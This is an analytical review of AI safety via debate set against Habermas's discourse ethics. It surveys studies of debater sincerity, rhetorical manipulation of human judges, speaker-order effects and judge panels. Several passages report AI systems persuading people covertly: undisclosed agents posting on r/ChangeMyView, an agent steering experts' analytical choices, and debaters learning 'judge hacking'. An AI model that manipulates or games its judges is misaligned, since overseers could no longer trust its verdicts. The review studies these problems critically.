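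This gap also affects the finding about belief. Suppose all four debaters and the judge believe that the teacher should act. If the judge picks that side in 85% of its verdicts, models that defend their own belief will win 85% of the time, even if the belief doesn't improve their arguments. The models did seem to share many priorities, such as those about laws and promises. A better test would use questions on which the debaters disagree and the judge has no clear preference.

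Human judges with firm views can learn from a debate, at least when the question is factual. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports gains of up to 15.2% in accuracy on claims about COVID-19 among judges with mainstream beliefs. Sceptical judges who had started out wrong gained 4.7%. Carro and colleagues used no human judges, so their figures can't show whether a person would be as hard to persuade on a moral question. Their debaters were also only somewhat more capable than the judge, and newer models have since surpassed all of them.

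### Better arguments for the side a model rejects

Carro and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments about the same question, each pair by the same debater, with one argument for the debater's belief and one against it. They didn't tell GPT-5-chat who had written the arguments or what the writer believed. It more often rated the argument against the writer's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Arguments for the writer's belief were slightly less aggressive.

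Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with people, for whom lying takes effort and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories, but doubt how far it applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that an unpopular answer needs more defending. Someone who says the teacher should report the cheating can rely on what most readers already think, while someone who says the teacher should ignore it has to explain what failing the exam would do to this student and why one exception wouldn't ruin the exam for everybody else.

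For Habermas, the outcome of a discourse should depend only on the better argument. Here the side that won less often tended to have the higher-rated arguments. If the ratings are right, something other than argument quality influenced the judge. But an argument can be clear, relevant and supported by evidence without justifying its conclusion, and GPT-5-chat may also have had moral leanings. Still, the ratings give developers a reason not to assume that a winning argument was the better one.

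### The advantage of speaking second

In the sequential format, the second debater could read the first one's latest argument before writing its own, and had the last word. Each pairing of models produced 290 sequential debates. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145, and would rarely win more than 162 by chance. In five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second debater won far more often than chance could explain.

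Carro and colleagues swapped which model spoke first, so differences in skill can't explain the second speaker's advantage. However, the first speaker also chose its side, often to please an imaginary judge, and the second speaker had to take the other. The second speaker may therefore often have ended up with the side the real judge preferred. Speaking second probably does help, since the honest program in the 2018 digit experiment also did slightly better when it moved second, but these counts may exaggerate the effect.

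Habermas's rules give nobody a right to the last word, but when debaters take a fixed number of turns, one of them must speak last. To avoid favouring the second speaker, Carro and colleagues (2026) used only simultaneous debates and swapped the order of the arguments.

### Monti's case against sincere machines

All this assumes that a model has beliefs it can express sincerely. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026), a philosopher at the University of Milan-Bicocca, denies that language models can be sincere or insincere in Habermas's sense. Habermas never wrote systematically about generative AI, so Monti works out what the theory implies.

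Monti starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of it. Habermas extended the idea to communicative competence, the ability to make validity claims to other people and respond to theirs. Monti grants that chatbots perform impressively but argues that they lack this competence because each validity claim depends on a relation they don't have.

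A claim to truth depends on a relation to the objective world, but a model's statements are related only statistically to its training text. A claim to rightness depends on belonging to a social world, where people live as peers and have obligations to each other. A claim to sincerity depends on an inner world. People support such a claim by acting consistently with the feelings they express, but Monti holds that language models have "no internal subjective states" for their actions to match.

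Monti adds that communicative agents can examine the rules they follow. If developers ban certain words, a chatbot can't contest the ban and revise it. He therefore calls language models linguistic machines, which can speak fluently without being communicative agents. A conversation may convince a user of something, but in Monti's view it can't convince the chatbot, so the exchange is really a monologue by the user.

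If a chatbot explained its statements by showing which training sources they were based on, it would at least treat the user as someone who is owed reasons, but Monti thinks the exchange would still fall short of a dialogue between equals.

### Does the argument beg the question?

Monti attributes a chatbot's talk of feelings to its human-like design. That is a reason to distrust such talk, but a system can give unreliable reports of inner states and still have some. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reviews relevant experiments. In one, a researcher inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model's reports about itself changed accordingly. Models showed a limited and very unreliable ability to report these changes. Other models, trained to behave in a particular way, could describe that tendency when asked.

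These experiments suggest that a model's report about itself can depend on its internal state, though they don't show that the model feels anything. Researchers can therefore test for a modest kind of sincerity, in which the report matches the internal state. Carro and colleagues' comparison of a model's statements with and without a judge to please is a cruder test of the same kind. Monti goes too far in saying that models have no equivalent of the human check on sincerity.

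His point about truth is also too strong. Most people know about supersonic airliners only from what they have read or been told, and they can still make claims about them. A debater that runs a disputed program and quotes the error message has checked its claim against more than its training text.

The point about rightness is stronger, and it doesn't depend on inner states. A student who says that teachers should report cheating is proposing a rule that will apply to her too, whereas a model that says the same thing in a debate takes no exams and won't be subject to the rule.

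Fenoglio reaches a conclusion close to Monti's on these grounds alone. The argument draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making an assertion means taking on a commitment. Others can ask for reasons, and a speaker who has none loses the right to be believed. Fenoglio argues that in exchanges with a language model, people alone decide whether the output is correct, answer for what happens when someone relies on it, and determine how much authority it has. On this account, the same would be true of a more capable model.

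A debater that loses in training receives less reward. This penalty changes its behaviour but does not by itself make it accountable, because accountability requires that others can demand reasons from the speaker and hold it responsible for them. Similarly, an owner can train a dog not to bark without thinking that the dog owes anyone an explanation.

Fenoglio accepts that no evidence about a model's behaviour could refute this view, because it concerns the model's place in a human practice and not its abilities. This means the experiments on introspection can't refute the argument, but it also limits what the argument can establish. People have given companies a legal position in which they can make contracts and be sued, though a company has no inner life. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a comparable position, so the conclusion applies to present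 arrangements and needn't be permanent.

### Does a judge need sincere debaters?

A judge may not care whether a debater is sincere, as long as it supplies good reasons. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot's sentences have meanings and can be true or false. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) takes a middle position, treating at least some chatbots as borderline cases that produce "proto-assertions". On either view, a judge who reads a debater's claim that the school's rules require teachers to report cheating can check it against the rules, whatever the debater believes.

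Other kinds of speech depend much more on the speaker. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a real apology requires capacities that chatbots lack, so they can produce only rote ones. In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) distinguish assertives, which describe the world, from expressives, which report the speaker's state of mind. They are wary of expressives from AI systems because it is unclear whether these systems have any state of mind to report, though they allow exceptions such as role-play.

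Their distinction would be useful in AI debate. If a debater writes that it feels deeply for the student, the judge should give this no weight, and developers could forbid such remarks. They could also tell the judge how the debater was given its side and what the same model answers when it has nobody to persuade. This wouldn't make the debater sincere, but it would help the judge interpret the debater's arguments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that designers can build systems that respect the norms of democratic discussion without treating those systems as citizens.

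Claims that the judge can't check are harder to handle. Suppose a debater says that most students who fail this exam leave school within a year. The judge has to rely on the debater's honesty or on the opponent's ability to expose a false claim. An opponent is a reasonable substitute for sincerity if it has the relevant information and an incentive to use it.

Nothing similar can substitute for sincerity when the question is whether people could accept a norm, as (D) and (U) require, because insincere agreement is no evidence that they could. If both debaters endorse a strict rule on cheating, the judge still has no evidence about whether students and teachers could accept it.

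### If the judge is the only participant

If Monti is right about the debaters and the judge is human, an AI debate is one person thinking a question through with the help of an elaborate tool, rather than a flawed discussion among three speakers.

Several of Habermas's conditions then no longer serve their usual purpose. Equal turns still help keep the tool from misleading its user, but the debaters have no rights for them to protect. The second speaker's advantage is a measurement error rather than an injustice. The debaters can't break the sincerity rule, so the duty of honesty falls on the people who design the debate and present it to the judge.

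This matters most for moral questions, because Habermas held that justifying a norm "requires that a real discourse be carried out" (quoted in Monti). A judge who reads two excellent cases about the teacher is still reasoning alone, as Kant's test asks a person to do, though with better material to work from.

Monti also worries about how such a tool affects its user. People use a shared language to work out what they need and value, and they revise that language by talking to each other. Chatbots contribute to this language without having needs of their own, and their developers can steer the values they express. Two debaters might frame the cheating case as a choice between compassion for one student and fairness to the rest, and the judge may then never ask whether so much should depend on a single exam. Debaters are good at attacking each other's claims, but if both are copies of one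 model, neither may notice a framing they share.

The judge in Carro and colleagues' experiment was also a model. By Monti's account, the debates that produced its 3,480 simultaneous verdicts on questions of opinion had no participants. The verdicts are still evidence of how models persuade each other. Training under the 2018 protocol is similar, because a model that predicts human verdicts judges most of the debates. If developers used this protocol to teach a model about right and wrong, nobody who could be convinced would be present for most of the arguments.

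## Rhetoric that sways a human judge: is the verdict uncoerced?

When a human judges the debate, at least one participant can be persuaded by reasons, and it matters whether reasons or something else decided her verdict. A debater may win because it has the better case, or because it wrote more than its opponent or sounded more like an expert. Habermas wanted people to give way only to the better argument, so he would ask why the judge reached her verdict as well as whether it is correct.

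### What rule 3 excludes

Read literally, rule 3, which bans internal and external coercion, is easy for AI debate to satisfy. A debater that can only send text to the judge can't fire her or cut her pay. The rule protects people who have a right to speak, and under the 2018 protocol the judge only reads until she gives her verdict, so no one is preventing her from speaking.

But the rule has a wider purpose, because threats are not the only force that can take the place of a better argument. When an estate agent invents a rival buyer, a couple can still refuse the house, but if they say yes, their decision has little to do with the house itself.

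Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that inspection by deceiving them. "Coercion" may be too strong a word for what the estate agent does, but a yes he gets this way is no evidence that the couple could accept the price if they knew the facts, and Habermas's principles (D) and (U) depend on what people could accept.

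### Open aims, concealed methods

In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas divided strategic action into open and concealed forms. A buyer at a flea market who offers £15 for a lamp and starts to walk away is acting openly, because the seller knows what he is doing. In concealed strategic action, at least one person pursues his own success while the others believe everyone is trying to reach an understanding. Habermas called this manipulation when the speaker knows he is deceiving the others. He also allowed for speakers who deceive themselves, like a manager who sincerely asks for everyone's views after making up his mind.

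AI systems have already taken part in concealed strategic action. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the tactics of AI agents in a discontinued field experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The agents posed as members and did not disclose that they were AI. The forum's members had agreed to hear counterarguments, but had not agreed to hear them from undisclosed AI.

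An AI debate is more honest than this if the judge knows that both debaters are trying to win. But she may still not know how, because the debaters can conceal their methods.

Habermas's theory of language suggests a way to tell the two apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the aim of an act such as asserting or promising can always be made plain, unlike the further effects people try to achieve through speech. A debater can say, "I mention the footprints because they lead to his door," without weakening the point. But saying, "I call them pedal impressions so that you will take me for a forensic scientist," would spoil the effect.

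### A contest over a stolen necklace

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much such methods affect human judges. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a dinner party, and it disappears. One AI debater accuses the thief, Fiona Duncan, and the other accuses an innocent guest, Colonel Barrow.

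Each debater has three turns: an opening that presents the facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal. Both debaters work from the same story and may not invent evidence. The rebuttal instructions require the debater to try to win and forbid drifting toward "synthesis or shared conclusions", which explicitly rules out the aim of discourse.

For each story, Liu and colleagues wrote one plain debate and then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in four styles that exploit known weaknesses in human judgment. They did this for both the side with the true answer and the side with the false one, and made two versions of each rewrite. That gave 17 debates per story and 68 in all. The 369 judges each read one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

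On average, the rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The figure is half the difference between how often side A wins when A uses the rhetoric and how often it wins when B does. A debater using one of these styles would therefore win about 58.6% of otherwise even debates.

| Style | What the debater does | Shift in points | 95% interval |
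|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Makes one early fact the reference point and keeps returning to it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Uses faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Writes more, with an additional reason and more facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

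No single style had a statistically significant effect, since every interval in the table includes zero. Only a fraction of the judges saw each style, so the study can show that the four together had an effect but not which of them caused it.

The verbose style is also a doubtful case of manipulation, because the longer arguments contained a second relevant reason and facts to support it. A judge who hears that Fiona's pointed heels dent the carpet and that her purse was large enough for the necklace has more reason to suspect Fiona than a judge who hears only about the heels. Habermas would want the judge to respond to that additional reason. Jargon and fallacies are much clearer examples of influence without better reasons, and their estimates are the two smallest.

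Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect. Six AI models judged every rewritten debate, and the researchers kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, and randomly chosen jargon would probably sway judges less.

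This selection resembles training under the 2018 protocol, which also reinforces whatever wins. A developer who trained debaters against a model of human verdicts would be filtering millions of arguments in roughly this way. But Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use, so they did not show that models would develop those styles through training.

The order of the speakers seemed to matter even more than the rhetoric. Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the debater with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Carro and colleagues found the opposite in moral debates, where the second speaker had the advantage. However, Liu and colleagues kept the order fixed within each story, so they were comparing two different pairs of stories, and the culprits in one pair may have been easier to spot.

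### Noticing the method

After the verdict, the researchers asked judges whether either side had seemed biased. Only 88 (30%) correctly identified the manipulated side. Those 88 had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. This is what one would expect if a concealed method loses its force once the listener notices it.

The comparison can't prove that noticing the rhetoric protected anyone, because the question came after the vote. People may find it easier to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

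A general warning may make a human judge harder to sway. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had been led to see it as politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a small amount of instruction about AI makes people harder to sway.

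But the people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment were mistaken, so whatever made them harder to persuade also made them harder to correct. A judge in an AI debate has a similar problem. She knows both debaters are partisan, but trusting each of them 20% less doesn't help her work out who took the necklace. Her suspicion helps only if she directs it at particular sentences.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that asks about the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections, as researchers have proposed for judges in court. The idea is attractive because they found that, among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A checklist might teach other judges to focus on physical evidence too, but the judges who did so may already have been better at solving detective stories.

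### Persuasion without an opponent

Rhetoric in a controlled debate is a modest test of what AI systems can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

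The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

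The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

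Those claims did not have to be true to persuade. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up.

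For Habermas, it matters a great deal why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add another reason, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one reason a listener cares about. Either would be compatible with argument, provided the claims are true. But people might also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

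In an AI debate between two copies of one model, both sides can write equally fast, but the judge has to keep up with both. Short turns therefore help protect her.

These effects mostly fade. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for elections but less so for AI debate, where a judge gives her verdict within minutes and training uses it immediately.

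Concealed persuasion changed opinion much less than open persuasion in a large field experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

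The experiment does not show that concealment makes persuasion weaker. The covert chatbot could argue only when economic policy came up, and most people rarely discuss that with a chatbot. Its users may therefore have seen very few arguments, while the open persuasion was concentrated.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) similarly argues that the strong effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. Neither point is very reassuring for a developer who relies on AI debate, because the judge's job is to read persuasive text to the end.

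Hidden influence can also be strong when it comes from an AI that is helping with the work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with the help of an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists, who didn't know this, followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

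The agent did not lie, and there was no right answer for it to hide. Holland and colleagues warn that even a correct verdict in a debate would not rule out this kind of influence.

### Does an opponent protect the judge?

Defenders of AI debate can reply that nearly all of this evidence concerns a single persuader. The specialists might have chosen differently if a second agent had argued for the other option. In a debate, each side gains by exposing the other's tricks, so the judge doesn't have to spot them alone.

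Liu and colleagues' experiment does not refute this defence. When they rewrote the manipulated side, they left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent answered the original points, not the new wording. If one debater described a dent in the carpet as "trace evidence of unauthorised access", the opponent couldn't reply that it was only a dent. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that the opponent cannot challenge.

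Another experiment gives the defence some support. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They told the model to argue either for or against the theory. The model could both raise and lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. But a later correction removed the effect of the misleading conversation.

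Correcting a claim afterwards is easier than rebutting it in a debate, where the opponent may be able to answer back. Costello and colleagues also found that telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. That instruction would not solve the problem in the detective debates, where both sides already had to keep to the facts of the story.

The defence also assumes that exposing rhetoric pays better than using it. Suppose two debaters have equally good cases and a style is worth 8.6 points to whoever uses it alone. If both use it, assume that the effects cancel out. Debater A's chances of winning are then:

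| | B argues plainly | B uses rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| **A argues plainly** | 50% | 41.4% |
| **A uses rhetoric** | 58.6% | about 50% |

Each debater does better by using rhetoric, whatever the other does, so training would push both towards it. The result might still be fair to them, and the better case might still win more often, but the judge would have to find that case among both debaters' fallacies and technical terms.

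Exposure could change these incentives if debaters lost votes when caught using rhetoric. In Liu and colleagues' data, the manipulated side won 48% of the votes of judges who identified it, close to an even chance. On that evidence, a debater has little to lose by using rhetoric, since it does about as well when caught as if it had argued plainly, and better when it escapes notice. An opponent's open accusation might do more damage than a judge's private suspicion, because it could make the judge doubt everything else the debater wrote.

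Debaters can also accuse honest opponents of using rhetoric. They can call a necessary technical term "jargon", for example, and the judge then has to decide whether the accusation is fair. A debater rewarded for exposing rhetoric might learn to allege it even where there is none, like the quibbling critics that Kenton and colleagues trained.

### How to test the defence

Researchers could test the defence by extending Liu and colleagues' design to many more stories and giving different judges different kinds of reply:

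1. The opponent's reply stays fixed, as in the original experiment.
2. The opponent reads the manipulated argument and writes a new reply of the same length.
3. The opponent does the same, with instructions to point out misleading rhetoric.
4. The opponent accuses a debater of misleading rhetoric when that debater has argued plainly.

If an opponent protects the judge, the judge should shift clearly less towards the manipulated side when the opponent writes a new reply than when the reply is fixed. If the shift shrinks only when the opponent is told to look for rhetoric, the protection comes from the instructions and may not last through training. The false accusations would show how much the protection harms honest debaters.

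The experiment would need far more than 369 judges. Based on the width of Liu and colleagues' confidence interval, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 650 judges per group if a new reply removed the shift entirely, and about 2,600 per group if it only halved the shift. The researchers should also repeat the test with debaters that have trained against human verdicts for a long time, because only training can show whether debaters win more often by exposing rhetoric or by using it.

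Researchers could measure the effect of wording on judges without the answer key that an accuracy score requires. They could give two groups of judges the same reasons for allocating an intensive-care bed by lottery, in plain words for one group and in technical language for the other. If the second group favoured the lottery more often, a better argument could not explain the difference, because both groups would have read the same argument.

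## From one judge to a panel: who takes part?

Suppose a town of 6,000 people has to decide whether to switch off its streetlights at midnight. Two AI models debate the question, and one resident reads the debate and decides in favor. Even if no rhetorical trick swayed her, the decision reflects only her own judgment. Under Habermas's principle (D), the rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it, including the nurse who walks home at two in the morning and the man with a streetlight outside his bedroom window.

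Since (D) refers to what people could agree to, the judge might guess correctly, but Habermas didn't want one person to guess for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a formula he adopted from the philosopher Thomas McCarthy, which shifts the emphasis from what each person can will to "what all can will in agreement". According to Habermas (1998), each participant's reasoned "yes" or "no" in a discourse lets the group consider that person's interests without breaking the bond between them. The nurse can't give that answer if a judge decides on the nurse's behalf.

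### Speaking for the absent

A town meeting would still leave out some of the people the rule affects, such as children, visitors and people who will move to the town in ten years. Habermas therefore allowed what he called advocatory discourses, in which the people present imagine themselves in the position of those who are absent and argue from there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, in the extreme case, two people might speak for every living person and for the unborn.

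This makes it harder to say what a real discussion adds. Christopher McMahon thinks (U) has two possible readings. On the weak reading, each resident works out separately whether the switch-off is in everyone's interest, and the rule passes if their answers match. On the strong reading, the residents make one joint judgment, and nobody has reached a verdict until all of them have.

McMahon believes that Habermas held the strong view and that it is incoherent. If each resident has to wait for everyone else's verdict, none has a reason to judge the rule from their own position. The strong view also seems to make it impossible to break a valid rule, because the rule stops being valid as soon as someone departs from it.

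The complaint about rule-breaking is less convincing. A shopkeeper who leaves his sign lit all night may still think the rule is right, in which case he has broken it without withdrawing his agreement. The complaint about waiting is harder to answer. The residents could form provisional opinions and revise them as others object, but they would end up with separate judgments that match, which is the weak view. Discussion would still be useful, because the judgments would match partly through what the residents learned from each other, but it would no longer be part of what makes the rule valid.

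The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that if two people may imagine what 6,000 others would accept, one person could apparently do the same, and a real conversation would have hardly any advantage over solitary reflection.

*Making Moral Decisions*, a 2001 dissertation that draws on Habermas, suggests a reply. It examines utilitarian, Kantian and virtue-based methods of deciding alone, argues that they don't always lead to accurate moral thinking, and recommends actual dialogue in small groups. This is plausible because real participants can correct what other people believe about them. In the streetlights example, somebody thinking alone may assume that the nurse is afraid of being attacked, but the nurse may say that she is used to the dark and has twice tripped over the same broken kerb.

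The reply works only for the people who are present. Two residents who talk for an hour correct each other's mistakes about their two lives, but they still guess about everyone else's. The objection therefore shows that the advantage of dialogue is a matter of degree, which grows when more of the affected people take part, or when those who speak for absent people consult them first and report back to them.

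### Could AI debaters speak for the absent?

A council could assign one AI model to speak for the night workers and another for the people the lamps keep awake. The models would have some advantages over human advocates. They could read every letter residents have sent about street lighting, and they wouldn't get bored with complaints from strangers.

They would also have to represent those people faithfully, and training under the 2018 protocol doesn't reward that. If the judge is more easily moved by fear of crime than by a broken kerb, the night workers' advocate will talk about crime. A human lawyer faces the same temptation, but the client can object or find another lawyer, whereas the nurse may not know that a model is arguing for her.

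The evidence on how well AI models stand in for particular people is indirect. Rahman et al. gave AI judges personas that imitated the demographic profiles and beliefs of people in their study of COVID-19 claims. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The higher accuracy is useful if the goal is accurate verdicts, but it also means the AI judges did not always give the same verdicts as the people they imitated. This is a problem for an advocate for the night workers, who is supposed to say what they would say, including their mistakes.

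The choice of model matters too. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues prompted some AI judges to hold a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in this role fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. If two models with similar instructions respond so differently to a debate, a council can't assume that either reacts as a real resident would.

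These problems are least serious for people who can't speak for themselves in any discussion. Nobody can ask the residents of 2060 about streetlights, so a human advocate would also have to guess what they want, and an AI advocate that reminds people at the meeting to consider them may be better than none. The council can ask the nurse, so it should do that instead of relying on an AI advocate.

### Judges who start from opposite beliefs

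If one person has to judge, it helps to know how much the verdict depends on who that person is. Rahman et al. recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The judges assessed factual claims from a set of 121, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. Each judge gave an opinion, went through three rounds with either two opposing AI debaters or a single AI consultant, and then answered again. The judges could question the AI models in every round, so they had a more active part than the judge in the 2018 protocol.

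Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. Mainstream judges (64.2% to 71.1%) and sceptics (62.0% to 69.0%) gained almost equally from debate. The paper's abstract gives figures of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which measure how much higher final accuracy was after debate than after consultancy. The difference for sceptics may be due to chance (p = 0.2).

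Most of the difference between the groups came from consultancy, which raised the sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% but lowered that of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 55.9%. When mainstream judges started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 39.5% still gave the right answer at the end. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of sessions with an opponent present.

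Debate therefore made how often the verdict was correct depend less on the judge's outlook. However, two people who are each right about 70% of the time need not be right about the same claims. If their mistakes were independent, a mainstream judge and a sceptic would agree on only about 58% of the claims. Rahman et al. also never had the groups talk to each other.

### Groups of human judges

Carro and colleagues went further by combining judges. Their 507 participants were not experts on the scientific topics in the debates, and each took part in only one session. Some judged alone. Others read a debate, answered, and then discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Still others discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers.

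The researchers also worked out what would have happened if judges had voted in groups. They formed the groups from data they already had, so nobody actually voted. In weighted voting, a judge who reported more confidence counted for more.

| Format | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | no discussion |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
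| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | no discussion |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | no discussion |

The discussion rows show how often individual members were right, and the voting rows show how often the group was right. The gains for the single judge and for both kinds of voting were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Discussion changed almost nothing, because accuracy had already improved when people read the debate.

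Most of the gain of nearly 20 points under weighted voting comes from the debate rather than from replacing one judge with a panel. Voting amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 64.8% at p = 0.6 and 35.2% at p = 0.4.

In this experiment, individual judges were right a little less than half the time before the debate, so voting made the initial accuracy look worse. After the debate, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time. A majority vote improved on that by about one percentage point and a weighted vote by about four. The percentages imply that there were 72 groups, with weighted voting giving the right answer in 47 and majority voting in 45. The advantage of weighting is therefore much less certain than the advantage of debate.

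The judges' confidence was somewhat informative. Among judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75% were right. But using only their verdicts would have meant ignoring almost three-quarters of the judges.

### Panels of AI judges

Adding AI judges costs less than adding human ones, and under the 2018 protocol a model would judge most debates anyway. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven AI judges and used prompts to give each judge a true or a false general belief. At the start, judges with the true belief outnumbered the others by one in half the panels and were outnumbered by one in the other half.

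No panel format significantly improved group accuracy between the start and end of discussion, and seven judges did no better than three. With weighted voting, the accuracy of a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 52.5% to 55.3%, which could easily be chance. Requiring the panel to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Results were near 50% partly because the study was designed so that half the panels began with a mistaken majority.

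The discussions also showed that AI judges tend to give way to the majority. In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges changed their answer. Habermas wanted people to aim for agreement, but to change their minds only because of better arguments. Requiring agreement doesn't give judges better arguments, so the rate probably doubled because of pressure alone.

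AI judges with planted beliefs gave up their answer more often when they were in a correct minority than when they were in a mistaken one. In panels of three they did so 25.8% of the time versus 17.7%, and in panels of seven, 16.5% versus 8.6%. The finding is uncertain because the difference was not statistically significant in a comparison that accounted for the judges' confidence (p = 0.22). It also isn't evidence that people on a jury give up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, since the judges were AIs.

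Panels made up of different models showed the reverse. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of correct minority judges gave in to the majority, compared with 27.8% of mistaken ones, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Part of that gain made up for an earlier drop from 61.3% before the debate. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

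Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had AI models choose the better of two answers and counted the votes from one, three or five runs of the same model. A small model's accuracy was 46.3% with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. On that test, errors within this family of models had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that the votes were always wrong together. Juries drawn from several model families also did worse than independent judges would have done. A panel of five AI judges may therefore be only slightly more accurate than one judge.

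### Judge hacking and the case for a jury

Debaters can learn in training to win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors and biases, which is called judge hacking. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic did this crudely, with remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper on judge hacking by Voudouris, Witte and Akata shows how a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the danger. A trick that exploits one juror's blind spot fails if most jurors don't share it. Suppose a misleading statistic has a 30% chance of fooling any one juror. If seven jurors respond independently, it fools a majority of them about 13% of the time. If they all have the same blind spot, it still succeeds 30% of the time. If it has a 60% chance of fooling each juror,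 seven independent jurors are worse than one, because it fools a majority of them about 71% of the time.

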